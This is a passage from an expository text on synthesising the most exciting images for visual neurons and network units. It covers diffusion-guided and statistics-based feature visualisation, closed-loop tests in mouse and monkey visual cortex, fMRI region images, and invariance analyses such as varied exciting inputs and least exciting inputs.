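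Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, used an encoding model to influence each of these steps. The main obstacle was that the model had been fitted to clean photographs, so its predictions for noisy images could not be trusted. Refitting it would have meant showing noisy images to the animals, so they instead rearranged the formula to estimate the clean image at each step. If a is 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 of the clean value and 0.6 of the noise. If a noisy pixel has a value of 0.9 and its estimated noise is 0.5, the estimated clean value is (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.75.

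One step of the method then works as follows:

1. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the current image, and the formula gives an estimate of the clean image.
2. The program shrinks this estimate to 100 by 100 grey pixels, sets its contrast to a fixed level and runs it through the encoding model.
3. It computes the gradient of the predicted response with respect to the noisy image, and scales the gradient to a norm of 1.
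4. It shifts the noise estimate by λ times this gradient, in the direction that makes the next image more exciting.
5. It removes part of the noise, adds a little fresh noise and moves on to the next step.

The energy scale λ sets the balance between the neuron's encoding model and the prior. With a low λ the result is close to an ordinary generated photograph, and with a high λ the encoding model dominates.

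To test whether the images depended on one model's errors, Pierzchlewicz's team used two kinds of encoding model for the same neurons in monkey V4. One took its features from an image classifier and had a Gaussian readout. The other learned its features from the recordings and had an attention readout, which lets the location that drives a neuron shift from image to image. For 90 neurons, they made images with one set of models and measured the predicted response in a separately trained set:

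| Model that guided the search | Model that scored the image | Gradient ascent | Energy guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

When the scoring model had a different architecture, the diffusion images scored 19% higher than the gradient ascent images in one direction and 24% in the other. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the first row.

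Even so, each architecture predicted much stronger responses to images made with its own kind of model. The Gaussian models predicted a response of 11.76 to diffusion images made with other Gaussian models, but 5.50 to those made with attention models. Much of what excites a model is therefore specific to its architecture, even with the prior. Both kinds of model also learned from the same recordings, so an image can transfer between them because they share an error. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the images to animals.

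One image took 46 seconds on average to compute, compared with 219 seconds for gradient ascent, a 4.7-fold speedup. The team estimated that an earlier V4 study, which used about 1.25 years of graphics-processor time to make its MEIs, would have needed about 0.25 years. Speed matters in closed-loop tests because researchers can lose track of a neuron, or its preferences can drift, while they compute the images.

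The researchers also varied λ from 1 to 10. At low values the images looked more like the photographs that excited the neuron most, and at a λ of 1 the predicted responses to them were similar to those for the best photograph in ImageNet. Predicted responses rose with λ and then levelled off or fell. At the setting used for the Gaussian models, the method failed on 3 of the 90 neurons. A λ that suits one model may not suit another, so researchers have to tune it each time, and their choice partly determines how natural the neuron's preference appears.

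A prior can also enter through the starting image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes feature visualisation for features inside a diffusion model. The search begins from a picture generated while the researchers amplified the chosen feature, and gradient ascent then adjusts a compressed version of that picture. This gives the search a sensible starting point, but anything in the original picture that doesn't affect the feature may remain in the final image.

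### Borrowing statistics from photographs

Some researchers avoid learned generators because it is unclear what the generator adds. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO. Like the V4 searches described earlier, MACO holds an image's striped patterns at their average strength in photographs and changes only their phases. It also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step.

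Under this prior, if a linear unit responds to a single striped pattern, the search can move that pattern into the best position but cannot strengthen it. The other patterns keep their random starting phases, so most of the image stays as it started. MACO therefore also computes a transparency mask, which hides areas that had little influence on the activation during the search.

Fel's team tested how looking natural affects activation by removing the method's parts one after another on a vision transformer. Removing the random crops raised the images' average class score from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. Over the same steps, the images became less natural, and their distance from real photographs of the class, measured in the network's features, grew from 618 to 707. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to depart from natural statistics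 to reveal a network's reliance on misleading cues.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gets closer to real photographs by replacing maximisation with a search for an image whose activations inside the network are distributed like those of real images. For a class unit, the real images are 50 random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

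VITAL runs the reference images through the network and, for each channel in several layers, sorts each image's activations at all positions from smallest to largest, then averages the sorted lists. It sorts the synthetic image's activations in the same way and changes the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between the two lists. Suppose that a channel has four positions and the averaged list for the references is 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image with activations of 4 everywhere has a higher total, 16 against 6, so maximising the channel would favour it. Its VITAL loss is large, however, at 10.5, the average of 16, 16, 9 and 1. An image that contains the pattern once, at any position, can reach a loss of zero. VITAL's images therefore contain fewer of the repeated patterns that fill many feature visualisations.

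Matching distributions would also copy anything that merely accompanies the unit's preferred feature, such as grass behind an animal's ear. To prevent this, Görgün's team can multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, calculated backwards from the unit. For the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted image showed mainly the cap and its colour, while the unweighted image showed more of the mushroom. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between an image people understand and one faithful to how the network reaches its response.

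They evaluated the images with 58 volunteers in three tasks:

- In the first, people saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image fitted it.
- In the second, they rated how well an image for an inner unit matched real patches that activate it.
- In the third, they described an image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name.

VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', and its weakest images scored about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others' weakest. A second study with 42 people tested whether the images helped them judge how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. For nine inner units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the method of Olah and colleagues.

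These results show that people can recognise what is in VITAL's images, but recognition is weak evidence about the unit. For a class unit without relevance weighting, the objective does not include the unit's own activation. The search copies the statistics of photographs of espresso, so people see espresso. In an experiment that supports this reading, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references. When CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, named the resulting images, its accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, but the original network still classified 99.9% of them correctly. The added references had changed how the images looked with almost no effect on whether the original network recognised them. The second study is more informative, because people had to use the images to predict something about the unit, but it covered only four class units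 and nine inner ones.

### Separating the unit from the prior

The simplest control is to generate images from the prior without guidance from the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares images that a diffusion model generates with and without guidance from a feature. If the unguided images also show dogs on grass, the grass in a guided image is weak evidence that the feature responds to grass. The researchers found that stronger guidance raised the activation and moved the images further from the unguided ones, and they conclude that an explanation should always be read relative to the chosen prior.

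Another check compares the image with a property of the neuron measured without the generator. In V1, Ponce and colleagues used gratings to measure the neurons' preferred orientations. Over six searches, the orientations in the part of the synthetic image inside the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the neurons' measured tuning, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. The inferior temporal cortex has no such simple standard, so there they used the synthetic image to predict responses to photographs. Photographs similar to the image excited the site more than dissimilar ones. But this test is not fully independent, because they measured similarity in the same layer of features from which the generator produces its images.

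The most direct evidence comes from testing the same neurons with two very different generators. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for each recording site in monkeys, one with an XDream-style generator, which mostly produces textures, and one with BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. Features that appear in both results probably come from the neuron, while those that appear in only one may come from the generator.

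For one site in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the texture search produced a brown curved surface, and the object search produced a birdlike animal on grass. The site fired about equally for both. The bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the texture image, which suggests that the site responded to the curve and that BigGAN added the rest of the bird and the grass. Someone who had seen only the realistic image might have concluded that the site was selective for birds.

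Across sites, the overlap was real but small. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best explained each site's firing. The median correlation was 0.13 between the two maps for one site and 0.004 between maps from different sites. When they compared whole images using a network's features, the average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for unrelated pairs. Most of what a viewer notices in such an image therefore depends on the generator.

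The realistic generator also failed more often in earlier visual areas. The table gives the number of searches that significantly raised the firing rate:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher who used only BigGAN in V1 would have found nothing, although all of those sites responded to better textures. How natural the image should be therefore depends on the area, and a search can fail because the generator cannot produce what the neuron prefers.

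Two generators can still share a bias, since both learned from photographs, and if a neuron responds to two unrelated patterns, each generator may find a different one. Editing the image avoids both problems. An experimenter can keep only the curved edge on a grey background, at the same contrast, and record again. If the neuron fires as strongly as before, it did not need the bird. If its firing drops, restoring the neck, the body and the grass one at a time would show which the neuron needs.

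## Do real neurons respond to the images made for them?

To find out whether a neuron prefers its MEI to other images, researchers have to record its responses to both and compare them.

### The mouse experiment

Walker and Sinz needed to record from the same cells on different days. They located each recorded cell in detailed three-dimensional scans of the tissue and paired it with the nearest cell from the other day. They repeated this with several scans and kept the most frequent pairing. They checked the pairs by comparing responses to photographs that the mice saw on both days, and paired cells responded much more alike than unpaired ones.

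Each mouse saw the MEIs of all 150 of its selected neurons, so each image also served as a control for the other 149 cells. Neurons consistently responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to the others, few of which raised a neuron's activity above baseline. The model's predictions for the MEIs had an average correlation of 0.68 with responses to single showings.

A neuron could pass this test if its MEI were merely better than images made for other cells. Walker and Sinz therefore also chose four rivals for each neuron:

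- **LN image:** the result of running the same search on the LN model, which estimates the neuron's linear receptive field.
- **Best Gabor:** the Gabor pattern with the highest response predicted by the CNN, from a grid of values for all six parameters.
- **Best masked photograph:** the best of 5,000 new photographs, according to the CNN, after a program had cut each one to the shape of the neuron's MEI mask and matched its contrast.
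- **Full-field photograph:** the same photograph without the mask.

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN image | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 (30%) | 10 (1%) |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 (62%) | 2 (1%) |
| Best masked photograph | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 (35%) | 11 (7%) |
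| Full-field photograph | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 (41%) | 11 (7%) |

Across all neurons, the MEI's advantage over each alternative was far larger than expected by chance. In single neurons, noise often hid the difference, even with 20 showings of each image. At the 5% significance threshold, about 2.5% of neurons would appear to prefer the alternative if the two images were equally effective, which is 19 of 750 neurons or 4 of 150. The LN images and Gabors did no better than this, but each kind of photograph beat the MEI in 11 neurons, almost three times the chance level. A few neurons therefore probably did prefer a photograph to their MEI.

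The Gabor comparison is the most relevant to the classical account of V1. If an LN model with a Gabor filter or an energy model were correct, an MEI could at most match the best Gabor. However, the Gabors were selected using the CNN's predictions, so the test would have left out any Gabor whose response the CNN underestimated. The Gabor and photograph comparisons also each come from a single recording session, both in the same mouse.

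The best masked photographs looked very much like the MEIs, although the search covered only 5,000 pictures. Corners and curved strokes like those in the MEIs are therefore common in natural scenes, so it is less likely that the MEIs are patterns unlike those the model was trained on. Strong matches were still rare. The model predicted that, on average, 80 of the 5,000 masked photographs (1.6%) would produce more than half the response to the MEI, and only two would produce more than three quarters of it.

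A larger collection would probably have included photographs that excited the neurons more. The full-field photographs were an even weaker control, because Walker and Sinz chose each one for its effect when masked, and a different photograph might have been the best without a mask.

### Better stimuli, worse filters

Walker and Sinz tested whether the MEIs beat the LN images only because the CNN had estimated the neurons' linear receptive fields more accurately than the LN model had. If so, the MEIs would be better linear filters. The researchers used each image as a filter by multiplying it pixel by pixel with each of 100 test photographs and adding up the products. They then checked how closely the order of these totals matched the order of the neuron's responses to the photographs. The LN images predicted the responses better than the MEIs did.

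An image that excites a neuron more than another can still predict its responses less well when used as a linear filter. Suppose again that a neuron responds with x₁ + x₂² to amounts x₁ and x₂ of two patterns. If x₂ is negative as often as positive in photographs, the response has no overall upward or downward trend with x₂, so the best linear filter is (1, 0). Shown as an image, (1, 0) produces a response of 1, while the MEI of the same norm, (0.50, 0.87), produces 1.25. But if the two amounts vary independently, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the output of the filter (1, 0) has a correlation of 0.58 with the response, compared with only 0.29 for the MEI. The MEI is the worse filter because it is chosen to maximise the response to a single image, while a filter has to work on average over all photographs.

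Walker and Sinz also fitted an LN model to the CNN's predictions instead of the neurons' responses. The resulting receptive fields looked almost identical to those fitted to the neurons. The CNN had therefore learned the same linear receptive fields, and its MEIs excited the cells more because it had also learned nonlinear features.

### Which neurons had a test

The success rates in the table apply to a narrow group of neurons. A program kept cells in the top half for reliability and in the top 30% for how accurately both the CNN and the LN model predicted their responses, relative to the noise ceiling. It then dropped cells too close together to tell apart safely. This left 206 to 346 cells per mouse, from which Walker and Sinz took the 150 for which the CNN had the largest advantage over the LN model.

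This choice favours the MEI over the LN image. But requiring the LN model to be fairly accurate excludes cells with almost no linear part, such as ideal complex cells. The 76% success rate against LN images therefore applies only to the selected cells, and the rate for V1 as a whole could be higher or lower.

### Pushing V4 beyond its natural range

In the same year, Bashivan and colleagues tested synthesised images in monkey V4. Each recording site was the signal from one electrode, which may combine several neurons. In one kind of test, they tried to drive a single site as hard as possible, and the images raised the targeted sites' activity above naturally occurring levels.

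The meaning of "natural" depends on which images are used for comparison. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, describe the natural-style images in these recordings as computer-rendered objects with random positions, sizes and poses on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The synthetic images contained abstract patterns and no nameable objects. Because the set of natural-style images was finite, some other natural image might produce a stronger response than any of them.

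Bashivan's team also tried to activate one site while keeping the others' activity low, which is harder because nearby sites often prefer similar things. Suppose site A has weights (3, 4) and site B has weights (4, 3). Among images with a norm of 1, the best for A is (0.6, 0.8), which gives A a response of 5 but also gives B 4.8. The best image for A that keeps B at zero is (−0.6, 0.8), which gives A only 1.4. Selective control therefore activates the target less strongly, and the model has to be accurate for every site involved, not only the target.

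Bashivan and colleagues report independent control of whole populations of sites, including sites with overlapping receptive fields. They say the method is not yet perfect and suggest that more accurate models would give more accurate control.

### Why accuracy on photographs is not enough

Whether that is true depends on what kind of accuracy researchers measure. Ren and Bashivan reanalysed the V4 recordings, which cover 232 sites in three monkeys, with 38 artificial networks as sources of features. They fitted each site's weights on natural-style images only, then predicted responses to other natural-style images and to the synthetic ones. They left out sites with unreliable responses. The table gives the share of the remaining sites at each level of accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

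| Correlation between predicted and measured responses | Natural-style images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Below 0.4 | 0% | 40% |

These figures are compatible with the successful control experiments, because an image can drive its target site very hard even if the model poorly predicts the site's responses to synthetic images in general. But the figures show that a model's good score on natural-style images is weak evidence that it can predict a site's response to the kind of image a search produces.

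When Ren and Bashivan fitted the weights on synthetic images instead, predictions for synthetic images improved, but almost none of the accuracy carried over to natural-style images. The network's features could describe the responses to either kind of image, but weights that worked for one kind failed for the other. This resembles the earlier two-pixel example, in which the training images left the right weights undetermined.

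Networks with adversarial training often generalised substantially better. In this training, a program slightly alters each photograph in whatever way most misleads the network, and the network learns to classify the altered photograph correctly. Its output then depends less on faint pixel patterns, which can also misdirect a search for a neuron's preferred stimulus.

*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version of it. Encoding models built on the two networks predicted the responses of monkey inferior temporal neurons to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used each model to make a series of images that should raise the site's response progressively, and showed them to the same monkey the next day.

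Firing reliably followed the intended levels with images from the adversarially trained network, but control was far weaker with images from the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network strengthened coherent outlines, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary network mainly altered textures, such as fur. A series of levels is a stricter test than a single comparison because the model has to predict how much each change affects firing, not just which image is best.

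Even models that control neurons successfully tend to overestimate how well the control will work. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes experiments that altered images to shift the activity of many inferior temporal sites at once in a chosen direction. The activity shifted as intended, but less than the model predicted and with more unintended change. The model was generally right about which directions would allow larger shifts.

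Searching for the image with the highest predicted response tends to select one whose response the model overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 images would each evoke exactly 10 spikes, and that the model's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest prediction would be about 16.5 spikes, but the neuron would still fire 10. The predicted response to an MEI is therefore a poor guide to the response it actually evokes.

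### Single neurons in V4

A V4 recording site can combine signals from several neurons, so its preferred image may be a mixture of simpler preferences. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* by separating the spikes of individual cells. They recorded more than 1,200 neurons in 100 sessions with two monkeys, using thin probes whose 32 contacts spanned 1.9 millimetres, enough to cover most of the depth of the cortex.

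Their encoding model took its features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and fitted a Gaussian readout for each neuron. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses to test photographs. The researchers computed MEIs for the 889 neurons with a correlation above 0.3. Some MEIs contained textures such as fur or grids, and others curves, corners or shapes like eyes.

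They inserted the probe anew for every session, so they could not return to the same cells the next day. In 24 sessions, they therefore completed the whole loop on the same day:

1. Show the monkey about 9,000 photographs, each for 120 milliseconds.
2. Identify the individual neurons, train the models and select the six neurons that they predict best.
3. Compute an MEI for each neuron, and pick the seven most exciting crops from 5,000 new photographs, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast.
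4. Show the MEIs and crops while still recording from the same place.

The researchers matched 82 neurons across the two parts of a session by spike shape, then discarded 27 whose responses to a fixed set of 75 photographs had changed too much. The remaining 55 neurons, all from one monkey, responded significantly more strongly on average to their own MEIs than to their matched crops. They also responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to images chosen for other neurons.

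The model predicted responses to the MEIs and crops about as well as responses to full photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both. This contrasts sharply with the gap that Ren and Bashivan found. The adversarially trained network is one likely reason, but the selected crops were pieces of photographs and Willeke and colleagues tested only the best-predicted neurons, which could also explain the contrast. Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets of images, but with 55 neurons the test could have missed a real difference.

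### Do neighbouring neurons prefer similar images?

Willeke and colleagues used MEIs for 889 neurons to study how preferences are arranged in V4. MEIs from the same probe insertion often looked alike, so the team asked 25 people to compare two sets of images, one from nine neurons in the same session and the other from neurons in different sessions. On average, people judged the same-session set to be more alike in 73% of sessions, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were laboratory members who already knew what an MEI was, but were not told which images came from the same session.

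The researchers then trained a network to place similar MEIs close together on a two-dimensional map. During training, they randomly rotated, rescaled and cropped the images so that these differences would have little effect on the map. They did not give the network information about which neuron or session an image came from. The map contained separate islands, which a clustering algorithm divided into 17 groups, including groups for eye-like shapes, grids and comb-like textures. MEIs from the same session were closer together on the map than expected by chance.

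Neurons at different depths along a probe tend to share preferences. This fits the idea that V4 is arranged in columns but does not establish it. In the study's public reviews, one reviewer pointed out that electrical signals shared by the contacts on a probe could make the neurons look more alike than they are. Willeke and colleagues replied that they used only well-isolated neurons and that their electrical grounding reduced this risk. They also cited a 2025 study that found sparse clusters for shape and texture in V4, but no columns.

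The 17 groups resemble feature visualisations from the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Willeke's team suggests that brains and artificial networks may share a way of encoding images. Both reviewers objected that the comparison could be circular, because the model used to make the MEIs relies on features learned by an image classifier. The researchers replied that the preferences are real because the neurons responded more to the MEIs than to matched photographs.

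The recordings address only part of the objection. They show that the MEIs excite the neurons, but a model built on a different kind of network might produce different-looking images that excite them just as much. It is unknown whether the groups would still resemble InceptionV1's features. One reviewer proposed repeating the analysis with other kinds of network, such as vision transformers, and checking which groups already exist in ResNet-50 before any fitting to neurons.

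### Human brain regions

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, but functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* studied responses to selected photographs and synthetic images. Shinkle and Lescroart later applied activation maximisation to an encoding model of the whole human visual system.

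Their model predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of about 78,000 features from 21 layers of Inception V3, another image classifier. They fitted it to responses recorded during two hours of film clips. Images for single voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field where those voxels respond. Images for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in a scene-selective region contained buildings and streets. The researchers compared these single-voxel images with what was already known about the regions, but did not test them in the scanner.

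They did test images for five whole regions: V3, an early visual area; LO, which responds to objects; FFA, which prefers faces; EBA, which prefers bodies; and RSC, which prefers scenes. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for any other region. If all the images were equally effective and the regions were independent, this would happen in at least four regions in a given person less than 1% of the time. The advantage was statistically significant in EBA, FFA and RSC for one person but only in FFA for the other.

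Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3, EBA and FFA responded significantly more strongly to the images made for them, so the images reflect preferences that people share, at least in those areas.

Unlike the experiments in mice and monkeys, this one looked for features that set one brain region apart from others. Before the search, Shinkle and Lescroart subtracted the average weights of the five regions from each region's own weights. The scanner test also measured differences between regions. The image that best separates FFA from the other four regions may not be the image that excites FFA most. The researchers did not compare their images with photographs, so the results do not show that a synthetic image excites FFA more than an ordinary picture of a face.

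### What a successful test proves

A successful closed-loop test shows that the synthesised image excites the neuron more than the other images tested. This rules out the image being a quirk of the fitted network. If the other images included the best one for a linear model, the result also makes a purely linear account of the neuron less plausible. An untested image might still excite the neuron more.

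In the earlier two-pixel example, the averaged model's MEI produced a response of 1.26. It would beat a rival such as (1, 0), which produces 1.00, but the neuron's true best image produces 1.41. The neurons in the mouse experiment that preferred a photograph to their MEI are probably real cases of this kind. Several different images can also excite a neuron about equally, as Ding and colleagues found in mouse V1.

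The choice of comparison images therefore matters as much as the number of neurons that pass. In most of these experiments, the model that made the MEI also chose the Gabors or photographs, so images that the model underrated were left out. A harder test would be to compare the MEI with images from a different source, such as an MEI from a model with another architecture or an image that XDream had developed for the same neuron.

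Researchers also use successful tests to justify conclusions about images that no animal has seen. For example, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* bases its conclusions about the images that excite neurons most and least mainly on model predictions, and cites earlier closed-loop tests as one reason to trust them. Tests of the most exciting images are weaker support for predictions about the least exciting ones, because a model that predicts strong firing accurately can still be wrong about suppression. The researchers found that their models were about equally accurate for responses above and below baseline, but they checked this only in neurons that do not fire sparsely.

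Walker and Sinz ran their loop only once, and suggest that further rounds could test images close to the MEI. If the neuron responded more strongly to one of these, the researchers could add the new responses to the training data, refit the model and start the next search from the better image. Each round would add data from the part of image space that the original photographs covered least.

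## Does one image describe what a unit does?

Even if an MEI excites a neuron more than any other image, it shows only where the neuron's response peaks. Quite different images may excite the neuron almost as much. The MEI also doesn't show which images suppress the neuron, or whether the neuron's preference depends on what else is in view.

### A cell with many best images

The energy model of a complex cell responds with

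r = (u · x)² + (v · x)²

where u and v are its two offset Gabor filters, each with a norm of 1. The best images contain nothing but these two patterns, and every such image with a norm of R has the form

x = R(u cos φ + v sin φ)

Changing the angle φ slides the stripes sideways within the receptive field, so φ is the phase of the image. Because u and v are at right angles to each other, u · x = R cos φ and v · x = R sin φ. The response is therefore

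r = R² cos² φ + R² sin² φ = R²

whatever the phase. An equal response to images that differ from one another is called an invariance, and this one is phase invariance. A search for the MEI returns a single striped patch and hides it. A simple cell with the filter u would give the same kind of patch, although it falls silent when the stripes shift by half a cycle. The MEI alone therefore cannot separate the two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel distinguished.

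For an image of this form, the gradient of r is 2x. Each step strengthens the image without changing its phase, so the final phase is the one in the random starting image. This would explain why Foldiak's repeated searches on one complex cell ended in different phases.

Repeating the search reveals the invariance only if it is exact, as Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Hubel and Wiesel thought that a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases. If those inputs vary a little in strength, one phase excites the complex cell slightly more than the others. In a simulated cell of this kind, every phase produced more than 80% of the maximum response, yet four of six searches ended on the same image.

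A small change to the energy model has the same effect. Suppose the second filter counts for 10% less, so that r = (u · x)² + 0.9(v · x)². The pattern v still produces 90% of the best response, but every search ends on u or its photographic negative. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the amount of u in the image by 1.2 and the amount of v by 1.18. If the search starts with equal amounts, the image contains only 19% as much v as u after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 300.

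For the same reason, the agreement between Erhan and colleagues' nine searches suggests that a unit's response has one highest peak, but not that it falls quickly away from that peak.

### Pushing the images apart

A search can produce several images at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this by adding a diversity term to the sum of the activations. Each image has a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. The diversity term penalises images whose Gram matrices are similar.

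For one unit, a single optimised image showed two eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the diversity term was added to the optimisation, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a unit in a later layer, the diversity term produced several kinds of ball.

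Olah and colleagues found that the diversity term sometimes added features unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. It may also make the images differ in unnatural ways, instead of, for example, separating footballs from golf balls as a person would.

A Gram matrix also discards position. If one channel is active on the left of an image and another on the right, swapping the two sides leaves the matrix unchanged, so the diversity term does not reward the swap. The term is therefore poorly suited to finding phase invariance, where the images differ mainly in the position of their stripes.

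Cadena and colleagues instead measured the distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce, position by position, in the layer before the unit. Their objective adds three things:

- the unit's activations for all the images;
- a weak image prior, which favours images that a model of photographs rates as likely;
- λ times the smallest distance between any two images.

The smallest distance works better than an average because images can be far apart on average and still include duplicates. Suppose six images of a complex cell's stripes each have a norm of 1. If three have one phase and three have the opposite phase, the average squared distance between images is 2.4, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. The smallest distance is 0 for the first set, which contains duplicates, and 1 for the second.

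The weight λ sets how much activation the search may give up for variety. Cadena's team raised it as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum (80% for the simulated complex cell). They applied the method to VGG-19, a CNN that classifies objects. For every unit in one of its early layers, they could at least double the smallest distance between the unit's images while staying above the 90% limit, and for some units they could increase it a hundredfold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so training must have produced most of the invariance.

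Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture wherever its elements fell. Others needed a shape in a particular place but tolerated small distortions of it. In ResNet-50, which had learned the same task, the researchers found almost no units of the first kind. Separate MEI-like images would probably not have shown this difference. When Cadena's team applied the method to a CNN fitted to monkey V1, it recovered the familiar simple and complex cells but no other kinds of invariance.

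### Mouse neurons that tolerate shifts in part of the image

The results in mouse V1 were different. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues computed 20 "varied exciting inputs", images that differed from each other as much as possible in their pixels while still reaching at least 85% of the model's predicted response to the MEI. Ding (2022) had called them "diverse exciting inputs" in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*.

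For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical, as they would be for a simple cell. For a few, they were stripes at different phases. Another group responded to any crop from a certain texture. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern while the other accepted different crops of a texture. The researchers call this bipartite invariance. They scored the variety of each neuron's images from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The scores of 10,228 neurons from 14 mice were spread continuously between these extremes.

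Showing the images to the mice confirmed that they excite the neurons, though somewhat less than predicted. Across 500 neurons, the average response to the 20 images was 75% of the response to the MEI, against a prediction of 85%. Ding's team then compared them with four other sets:

| Images | Average response, relative to the varied exciting inputs |
|---|---|
| MEI with random changes | 55% |
| Photograph patches similar to the MEI | 63% |
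| Crops from one texture, filling the receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture crops in the other | 86% |

The first two sets were closer to the MEI in pixel space than any of the varied exciting inputs, but they drove the neurons less strongly. This shows that the neurons tolerate particular changes rather than any small change. The last two sets tested the bipartite description. The third set produced less than a third of the response, though it should have worked well if a neuron accepted shifts everywhere. The fourth set was far more constrained than the original images, which could take any form, but it drove the neurons almost as strongly.

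A neuron could also seem invariant to differences between images because they are too fine for the mouse to see. To check this, Ding's team showed mice pairs of varied exciting inputs and used the activity of the whole V1 population to predict which image the mouse had seen. The predictions were right 80% of the time for the median pair, compared with 50% by chance. The population therefore distinguished the images, even though the target neuron's response barely differed between them.

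Most of the tested neurons came from the more tolerant end of the scale, but a further test on randomly chosen, well-predicted neurons gave similar results. The measured variety also depends on the 85% threshold, since a lower one would admit more varied images. In a search through 41 million crops of photographs, only 0.006% reached the threshold in the model, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. The crops looked like the synthesised images but varied less, so even a collection this large would have understated the invariance.

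The bipartite structure suggests a function that an MEI does not reveal. In 77% of neurons, the shift-tolerant part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, so such a cell might respond to the edge of an object whose texture is finer than its background. Ding's team tested this in the model using bird outlines, with different gratings filling the bird and the background. The most activating image contained a boundary for 99.1% of the model's V1 neurons, while most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating. The mice did not see these images, so this evidence comes only from the model.

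Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells gain invariance by pooling less tolerant cells also predicts that a neuron will tend to be more tolerant than the neurons that send it signals. Ding's team tested this in a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher for variety than the sending neuron. For pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting, the difference was 0.14. This fits the prediction, but the gap between connected and unconnected pairs is small, and all the connections came from only 19 sending neurons.

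### The least exciting input

The least exciting input (LEI) is the image of the allowed contrast that minimises the predicted response. For the classical models, it adds almost no information beyond the MEI. An LN neuron with a rising curve responds least to x = −Rw/‖w‖, the photographic negative of its MEI. A complex cell in the energy model does not respond to any image without stripes of the right orientation and spacing, so countless unrelated images are LEIs.

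*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes MEIs and LEIs synthesised for neurons in macaque V1 and V4. The researchers also ran 1.2 million photographs through the fitted models to find each neuron's most and least activating ones. Many of the V1 neurons' LEIs differed from the MEI in orientation, stripe spacing, phase or texture, often in several of these at once, rather than being its negative or stripes at right angles to it. In V4, the LEIs contained definite contours, textures and colour combinations.

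The researchers applied the same screening to simulated cells. The least activating photographs for a simple cell had its preferred orientation but a different phase, while those for a complex cell had nothing in common. The real neurons' least activating photographs resembled one another about as closely as their most activating ones did, as measured by a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. In V1, the resemblance was stronger than chance among the least activating photographs for 281 of 315 neurons, and among the most activating photographs for 293.

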